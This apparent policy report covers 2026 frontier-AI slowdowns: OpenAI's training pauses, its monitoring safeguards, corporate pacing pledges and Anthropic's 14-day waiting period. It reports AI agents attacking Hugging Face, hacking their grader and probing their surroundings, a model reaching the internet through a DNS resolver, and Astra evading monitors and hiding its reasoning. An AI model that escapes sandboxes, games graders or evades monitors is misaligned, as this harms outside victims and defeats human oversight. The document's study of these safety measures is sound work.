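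OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". When agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The company had monitors that read a model's written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. According to 杨's report on a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated the system.

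Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that an unreleased research model drove most of the attack and that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI found evidence that its training may have accidentally encouraged this behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. Reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the rewards it earns, is therefore a sensible place to slow down.

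### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

The slowdown began before OpenAI made any finding about Astra. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates this pause to late July.

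The finding came on the night of August 6, after several days of tests. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The company paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

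On August 18, OpenAI gave a fuller account, which revealed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold.

| Work | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using tools with possible internet access | Immediately after the July incident | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Late July | After two weeks |
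| Astra work below the new security requirements | August 7 | As each workload complied; many were still paused on August 18 |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | By August 18 | August 28 |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | By September 1 | Still on hold on September 1 |

The slowdown was partial. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and tests, partly to check how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. It reported no pause in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It moved safety and alignment research into the more secure environments first to minimize delays to that work.

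OpenAI estimated that the monitoring in its new safeguards used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. With a fixed amount of computing power, the company could therefore do about a sixth less of that activity. The monitoring covered only certain uses of OpenAI's stronger models, such as reinforcement learning with tools, so the 20% does not apply to all of the company's computing.

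In this system, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Chief executive Sam Altman told reporters that several research findings, rather than a single event, had led to the slowdown, 杨 reported. The findings included varying degrees of misalignment in models that were improving faster than expected. Executives would not estimate how long the delays would last.

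Anthropic did not think it needed a similar pause, arguing that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported on training pauses at both companies.

### How the large run resumed and Astra came out

OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. The hold had lasted at least ten days and possibly about a month, but OpenAI did not say when it began. The run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold did not directly delay the version OpenAI was about to release.

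OpenAI published little evidence for its decision to restart the large run. On August 18, it said it would use smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment before proceeding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, explains only that the large run restarted once the new safety and security requirements were in place. It does not report what the smaller runs found or what result would have kept the large run on hold.

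In the same document, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and gave much more detail on this finding. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that could take control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a single file.

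OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI argued that its safeguards now sufficiently reduced the risks of people misusing the model and of the model acting without permission.

In a misuse test that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past Astra, although users would also face separate filters. To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI drew on the July incident and set very hard hacking tasks with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

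The second result is encouraging but limited, because a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its system card to caution that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to commit sabotage. OpenAI had based its August response on three safeguards, which were monitoring, alignment and security. With weaker monitoring, it was relying more on Astra's alignment, which is the hardest of the three to verify.

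### A second escape in September

The new security measures failed within weeks. On September 20, an internal research model in training was working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet. It reached a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring detected the breach within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff should have paused the run within about half an hour of the alert unless they could show that the alert was false.

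OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, testing them, and using them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This time the company set a clear condition for resuming, which was to confirm that it had closed the gap and then test the system further by attacking it. Work resumed on October 1 after an 11-day halt, according to *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

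The breach was much less serious than the July attack, and the monitoring worked. But the breach undermines OpenAI's August judgement that its research environment was secure enough to restart the largest run.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has a reasonable case that it complied. It announced stricter requirements as soon as it suspected that Astra might be Critical, and paused any work on the model that didn't meet them. This was 25 days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. Pachocki said that some of the new protections went beyond what the framework required.

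Pausing individual workloads also fits the framework better than stopping everything. In it, OpenAI instructs its Safety Advisory Group to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

However, OpenAI did not "halt further development" in the plain sense of the phrase. Some Astra training and testing met the new requirements and continued. Even on August 18, the company wrote only that it had "started implementing" its stronger requirements for frontier research.

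Not For Private Gain also objects that OpenAI declared Astra Critical and restarted its largest run without first updating the framework, although OpenAI had said it expected to update it first. The group calls the safeguards "improvised at the moment of need", but credits OpenAI with slowing down and recognising that the framework needed to change.

The strongest criticism of the slowdown is that in August OpenAI was choosing its safeguards while deciding whether they were good enough, with a major model waiting for release. If a company writes its standard beforehand, outsiders can check whether the company meets it.

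Other critics thought the halt should have begun in July. The Fortune article *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) quoted three people who suspected that the models behind the Hugging Face attack had already reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model met the criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this attack did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

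Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also thought a plain reading put the models at Critical, but he saw room for dispute. A model can reach the threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the July attack may not have involved the most serious kind. A model can also reach it by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Whether the models met this second test depends on how well protected Hugging Face was and how new the attack was.

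OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In September it described Astra as the first model it was designating Critical, so it had evidently not rated the July research model Critical. That rating would have required OpenAI to specify Critical safeguards before resuming the model's development.

Johnson also objected to how OpenAI had applied the rules for the lower level, High. The framework requires protection against misalignment before OpenAI uses a model with High cyber capabilities on a large scale internally, and OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol that rating. In February, when critics accused OpenAI of neglecting this rule for an earlier model, it replied that the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Johnson argued that the model behind the July attack clearly could. The lack of monitoring is hard to reconcile with the rule's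 purpose, though OpenAI might answer that a test is not a large-scale deployment.

OpenAI followed the framework's general rule that a Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development, at least by its own judgment of what was adequate. But it did not carry out the halt that most readers would have expected from the wording. Whether that broke the promise depends on whether a list of security measures announced on the day counts as specifying a standard.

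### The same clause applied to self-improving AI

The slowdown is good evidence that OpenAI will accept delays and high costs before it is certain a model is dangerous. That matters for self-improvement, where certainty may come too late. But OpenAI would face a harder decision if the danger were automated AI research.

Experts could watch Astra break into a browser, but no single demonstration can show that a model has made a company's research five times as fast. The July incident also had an outside victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack and reported it to the police before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. If research sped up dangerously inside OpenAI, there might be no victim to report it.

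Self-improvement would also require a different remedy. Engineers could isolate networks and extend monitoring within weeks. But if OpenAI again paused only the work that failed its security requirements, a self-improving model could continue its research just as quickly in a well-secured environment.

OpenAI could also release Astra while restricting its most advanced hacking abilities. Restricting a model's research ability would cost the company far more.

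OpenAI has since adopted a rule that might work better than the halt clause. 凤凰网 reported in November that OpenAI now requires a safety case, with stronger evidence during training that a model behaves safely, and will pause training or delay release if the model falls short. OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because the model needed more time to meet the standard. If OpenAI applies this rule to models that speed up AI research, it could stop one without first deciding whether the model is Critical.

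## What company leaders and staff have said about slowing down

OpenAI's slowdown in August followed a written policy with thresholds and procedures. Company leaders and staff have also discussed slowing down in essays, open letters and social media posts, without any procedure requiring them to follow through. Most of these statements describe what the whole industry or a government should do. On September 12, 2026, leaders of four companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow, but they said almost nothing that committed any of them to slowing down alone.

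### OpenAI's early suggestions, 2023 to 2025

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that is generally smarter than people. He wrote that society could not and should not stop developing AGI forever. But he also wrote that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models".

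Altman proposed no date and no specific limit, and the idea depended on several companies agreeing. It also covered only computing power, so developers could have honoured a limit while improving their algorithms as fast as they liked. Better algorithms are a large part of what automated AI research would produce.

OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) that safety research could inform global decisions, such as "whether the whole field should slow development to more carefully study these systems", as AI came closer to recursive self-improvement. It did not say whether the field should slow down, or what OpenAI would do if the rest of the field carried on.

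It was firmer about superintelligent systems, saying that nobody should deploy them without being able to align and control them. That rule doesn't cover development, where most of the danger from automated research lies.

### Anthropic's conditional offer, June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic made a more specific offer at the end of *When AI builds itself*, its post about how much of its research Claude was doing. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the post, thought the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI work to give society and alignment research time to keep up.

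Anthropic said "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were systems for checking that developers around the world had slowed or stopped, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The word "expect" makes this more a prediction about the company's behaviour than a promise.

The conditions are also very hard to meet. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries took decades to build the trust and equipment for verifying arms treaties, and Anthropic did not think the world had that long. It promised to research verification and to organise talks with policymakers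 and other companies. It wrote that it could also pause alone immediately, but that this would accomplish "much less".

Some accounts overstated what Anthropic had asked for in the post, which was the option of a pause. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as urging an industrywide pause, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described it as calling on the major laboratories to slow down or pause.

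Both also mentioned Anthropic's plans to go public. Fudan University said the company had reportedly filed for a listing days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that the call to be ready to slow down came from one of the fastest-moving companies. The timing does not prove that Anthropic was insincere, but the offer would not require it to give anything up until somebody built a verification system, so it was weak evidence that the company was willing to make sacrifices.

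OpenAI's leaders made a similar request four days later. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) asked for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The same document listed building an automated AI researcher, the technology most likely to require such a slowdown, as the first of OpenAI's three main goals.

### The employees' request, July 2026

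In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually had 1,386 signatures. They warned that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They did not expect a company to solve this alone, because each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

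The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and governance needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that society might need extra time later and had no way to get it, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The statement is notable mostly because the people who signed it run the research it is about. They included Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist. Summer Yue, Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk, who helps to assign risk levels under its safety framework, also signed. Their signatures did not bind their employers, and several of them could have slowed some of that research without help from the US government.

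People who published personal comments with the statement differed over how to proceed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government became involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing would work only internationally and warned that doing it badly could make things worse. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that many AI leaders, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had already publicly supported the ability to slow down.

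In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz writes that the news about OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face alarmed many people who were discussing when it would be prudent to slow down.

### OpenAI's chief scientist promises to hold back

On September 6, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" (Pachocki, 2026). He did not think any company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards.

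This was partly because OpenAI could rely less and less on monitoring its models' written reasoning. Pachocki said newer models are better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

The promise does not depend on what rivals do, which makes it stronger than Anthropic's June offer. But Pachocki did not say what evidence would make it necessary to hold back, so OpenAI can decide that it is not yet necessary. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He did not think researchers should collectively accelerate AI research greatly, particularly in the short term.

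A company could keep a promise to stop scaling one model and still do nearly as much work as before. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* cites OpenAI's figures for the week after the company restricted work on Astra in August. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

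According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI also admitted that month that it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. The company thinks development should depend on keeping people in control.

### Amodei's essay of September 12

Amodei had helped lead a company that wanted to show AI could be built both carefully and profitably. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that this was no longer enough and that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

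Amodei gave two reasons. One was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The other was the Hugging Face attack, in which agents had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but similarly misaligned group of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every frontier developer to act as though the incident had happened to it.

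Amodei described pacing as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they had. He distinguished this from a pause, writing that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not deceive people or act independently in any serious way, so studying them for those dangers was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn plenty from current models, and he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

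His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.
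3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking account of how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Anthropic's immediate commitment was therefore to let evaluators observe its work, and it did not limit the pace of that work. Amodei left it to governments to negotiate with other countries, help rivals coordinate legally and make other companies accept evaluators.

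ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei thought the easiest international agreement would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expected an agreement to test models before release to be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement to be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

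### How the lead over China limits a slowdown

Amodei says that without an agreement with China, any slowdown by democracies would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If they slowed down more than that, he argues, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create a serious security risk.

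If Chinese companies continue at full speed, American companies can gain only as much extra time as their lead before being caught, however much they slow down. Suppose the American companies are nine months ahead and cut their pace in half. The Chinese companies catch up after 18 months, during which the American companies make nine months' worth of ordinary progress, so the slowdown has given them nine extra months. If they instead slowed to a quarter of their usual pace, the Chinese companies would catch up after 12 months, and the American companies would again gain nine months.

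In this simple model, the extra time always equals the lead, however much the companies slow down. Democracies could gain the year or two that Amodei wanted by coordinating only if their lead was at least that long. Otherwise, they would need to lengthen the lead or persuade China to slow down too. The model assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, slowing American companies would also slow them, and there would be more time.

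### Nine hours of agreement

Berkowitz reported the timeline for Axios. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later, Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI division, formerly xAI, wrote on X, "Dario is right." Altman responded at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, responded at 7 p.m.

Musk agreed with the essay but promised nothing. Hassabis replied that it "points towards the right path forward" and that its details needed "working through", which left Google free to accept or reject any of them.

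In a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. He called giving independent evaluators employee-like access "a great idea" and added, "we will do the same". In an interview released the same day, he announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That decision could relieve some commercial pressure on the company, but it does not itself slow OpenAI's research.

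Sorting the year's statements, and the two earlier ones from OpenAI, by what they commit the speaker to shows how few are promises.

| Statement | Kind | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, February 2023: limit the growth of compute | Suggestion to the industry | Leading developers would have to agree |
| OpenAI, November 2025: consider slowing the whole field | Open question | OpenAI gives no answer |
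| Anthropic, June 2026: slow or pause | Conditional offer | Others at the frontier verifiably do the same |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026: be able to slow development | Request to governments and the industry | Needs an international organisation |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026: develop tools for pacing | Request to the US government | No slowdown requested yet |
| Pachocki, September 2026: withhold further scaling | Promise | "As needed", with no stated trigger |
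| Amodei, September 2026: accept embedded evaluators | Promise | None |
| Amodei, September 2026: limit the pace of progress | Request to rivals and governments | Legal support, and the lead over China |
| Altman, September 2026: accept evaluators | Promise | No date given |
| Musk and Hassabis, September 2026 | Endorsement | No action promised |

Only Pachocki's promise deals directly with how fast a company will go. Amodei also wrote, in a parenthesis in the November sequel to his essay, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He still considered a general halt infeasible and undesirable.

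### Trump, Sacks and other doubters

The plan needed government help, and President Donald Trump rejected it almost immediately. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Trump argued that pacing would give China an advantage and blamed "negative forces" for the concern. On September 14 he called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Grech complained that neither Altman nor Musk publicly defended their position against Trump in the following days.

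David Sacks, a former Trump official, also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. But on September 12, Berkowitz reports, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture here means established companies getting rules that protect them from competitors.

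This is a fair test of companies that say the danger is urgent, but failing it would not prove bad faith. A company might sincerely believe that if it slowed down alone, someone less careful would take the lead. Anthropic had made that argument for months before the essay.

Altman partly accepted the challenge. ABC News reported that he welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Anthropic responded in September with its commitment to evaluators. In November it added a delay to training and a 14-day wait before some internal uses of new models.

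Companies that agreed to limit their progress could face legal trouble, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Altman's comment partly supports their view, since companies can do much of the safety work alone. But an agreement to limit the pace of progress restrains competition by design.

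In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a shorter version for his newsletter, Karpf added that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the share sale. He also rejected Amodei's comparison of METR with bank supervisors, because governments back those supervisors with serious penalties.

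Anthropic's lead means it would gain if every company froze in place, but also that it has the most to lose by slowing first. A large sacrifice that rivals do not have to match would distinguish concern from self-interest, and giving evaluators access is only a modest one.

Politics may also have been a motive. The essay appeared less than two months before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were pressing for action and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

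### What the other companies did next

On September 29, executives met Trump at the White House. They included Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

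The accord moved towards the first step in Amodei's plan but not towards slower AI development. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

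**OpenAI** did more to slow down than the other companies that had endorsed the essay. It called an 11-day halt after the September escape and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Both steps were responses to problems with particular models, and fit Pachocki's promise to hold back when necessary. Neither set a lasting limit on speed, and in November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first model rated High for self-improvement.

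**Google** announced Gemini 4 Argon the day after the White House meeting and introduced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, four weeks later. Pacing, as Amodei uses the term, allows new models, so these releases did not contradict Hassabis's endorsement, but they make it hard to see what the endorsement changed.

SpaceX's AI division and Meta joined the accord. Musk's agreement with Amodei was less of a change of position than it looked, because he had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Zuckerberg had not been part of the exchange on September 12. His White House remarks, as reported by Open Magazine, did not concern the speed of development. He spoke of several layers of audits and controls, and of the need for the public to trust that the technology works as intended.

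**Microsoft** was not among the six companies that Open Magazine named at the meeting. Its clearest statement about stopping is still in its safety framework, where it promises to pause if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk.

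## Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. It had also put off training its next model until at least January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei presented these measures as first steps towards legal requirements he wants for every frontier developer. Unlike Anthropic's offer in June to slow down, these measures do not depend on rivals doing the same. However, the wait is short and voluntary, and simulations suggest that it would delay the most dangerous systems by only weeks.

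### What Anthropic announced

The waiting period applies to each new model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". For 14 days after training such a model, Anthropic will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Staff can still use the model for safety and security work during that time, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

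Amodei argued that even a 14-day wait would prevent the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reported that he also thought the wait would give researchers more time to study a model before it contributed to the next one.

Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

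Some reports confused this delay with a separate pause in releases. For example, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to the public release of the company's latest model. Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. Johnson also quoted Amodei as saying that Anthropic had limited its own use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

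Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely. Most came from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh adds that Anthropic's own models found many of them, and that the company now keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters.

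### How firm each measure is

Parekh notes that Amodei called the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Amodei hopes to "formalize" them over time. Anthropic could do that in the framework on the pace of development that it plans to publish by January 15, 2027.

| Measure | Status | What would end it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Experiment | Anthropic's decision; it may also lengthen the wait | Only people with inside access could see how staff use a model |
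| Pretraining delay | Under way | Anthropic being satisfied with its safety and security progress, in January at the earliest | The start of training is not visible from outside |
| Pause in general releases | Under way | Anthropic judging its misuse classifiers good enough | Anyone can see whether a new model comes out |
| Staff moves | Dozens done, over 100 in progress | Anthropic reassigning people | Only people with inside access could confirm the numbers |
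| Security fixes | Over 18,000 done | Not applicable | The total is Anthropic's own and does not show how serious the issues were |

The embedded evaluators are best placed to check. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture now have "employee-like access" at Anthropic. They could in principle look at records of how staff used a new model in its first two weeks, but they cannot make Anthropic continue the wait.

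They would also need to know when the 14 days begin. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the period begins only when training ends, a company could use a nearly finished checkpoint for research beforehand. Anthropic might not do this, but a rule for the whole industry would have to prohibit it.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), posted on LessWrong 19 days before the essay, deals with this problem. It suggests that a developer file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the developer could not later substitute a different model. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for instance if a newly patched model could stop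 a harmful one.

Under this proposal the wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. These include problems that appear only when many agents work together, or when a model works on a long task. Fourteen days may not be enough to find them. Anthropic's waiting rule also doesn't require a model to pass any test. After two weeks, the rule no longer restricts the model, whatever the tests have found, and Anthropic would need another reason to keep holding it back.

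The exemption for safety work is sensible because it gives safety researchers a two-week head start with the better model, but it creates another difficulty. Some work advances both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could improve both its alignment and its usefulness as a researcher. The rule depends on what the research is "aimed at", which an evaluator would find harder to judge than whether anyone had used the model at all.

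### The longer wait that Amodei wants in law

Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" for frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". A qualified government agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of 60 days. The Straits Times took the gap as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors.

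The gap fits Amodei's general position. A law would hold back Anthropic's American rivals too, so the company would lose less of its lead in a 90-day wait than if it waited alone. But Anthropic has not tested how much longer it could wait alone without falling too far behind, and 14 days is a modest first step for a company that considers the danger urgent.

The waiting period is one of the essay's five principles. The others are risk assessments before training and internal use, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, and a rule to pace the frontier. That last rule would let the government block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds if their safeguards had not improved to match. Johnson reports that Amodei was also open to limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, but preferred blocking models because it gives companies a reason to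 make them safer.

Amodei also hopes that rivals will follow Anthropic's example without a law, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but worries that candidates may name a practice just to seem a good fit, which would mislead the other companies. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence at the same time, and considers its safety standards inadequate even as an example.

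### How much progress a waiting period costs

A 14-day wait sets research back by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. The size of the setback depends on how much better the new model is.

Suppose that a company's research moves at a speed of 1 without AI, 1.8 with the old model and 2.0 with the new one. These numbers are assumptions for the sake of the example, not measurements of any Claude model. Over the two weeks:

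- With the new model, the company would make 14 × 2.0 = 28 days' worth of progress at the speed it would have without AI.
- With the old model, it makes 14 × 1.8 = 25.2 days' worth.
- The difference is 2.8 days' worth, which the new model can make up in 2.8 ÷ 2.0 = 1.4 days.

The wait therefore delays the company by 1.4 days. In general, the delay equals the length of the wait multiplied by (1 − old speed ÷ new speed). In the next table, the old model's speed stays at 1.8, while the length of the wait and the new model's speed vary.

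| Length of wait | New model's speed is 2.0 | New model's speed is 2.4 | New model's speed is 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.4 days | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 6 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 9 days | 22.5 days | 45 days |

If the new model is a small improvement on the last, even the 90-day wait delays research by only nine days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the same wait delays it by a month and a half. A waiting period is therefore most effective after a large jump in ability, when researchers have the most to learn about the new model. In this example, a single wait can never delay research by more than its own length, however good the new model is.

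The wait also matters more if new models arrive more often. At OpenAI's Critical pace of one generation every four weeks, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capabilities research half the time. With a 60-day wait, researchers would always be using a model at least two generations behind the newest.

### What more detailed models predict

The example covers one wait, but a company would repeat the wait for each new model, and delaying one model also delays later ones. A simulation by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, accounts for this.

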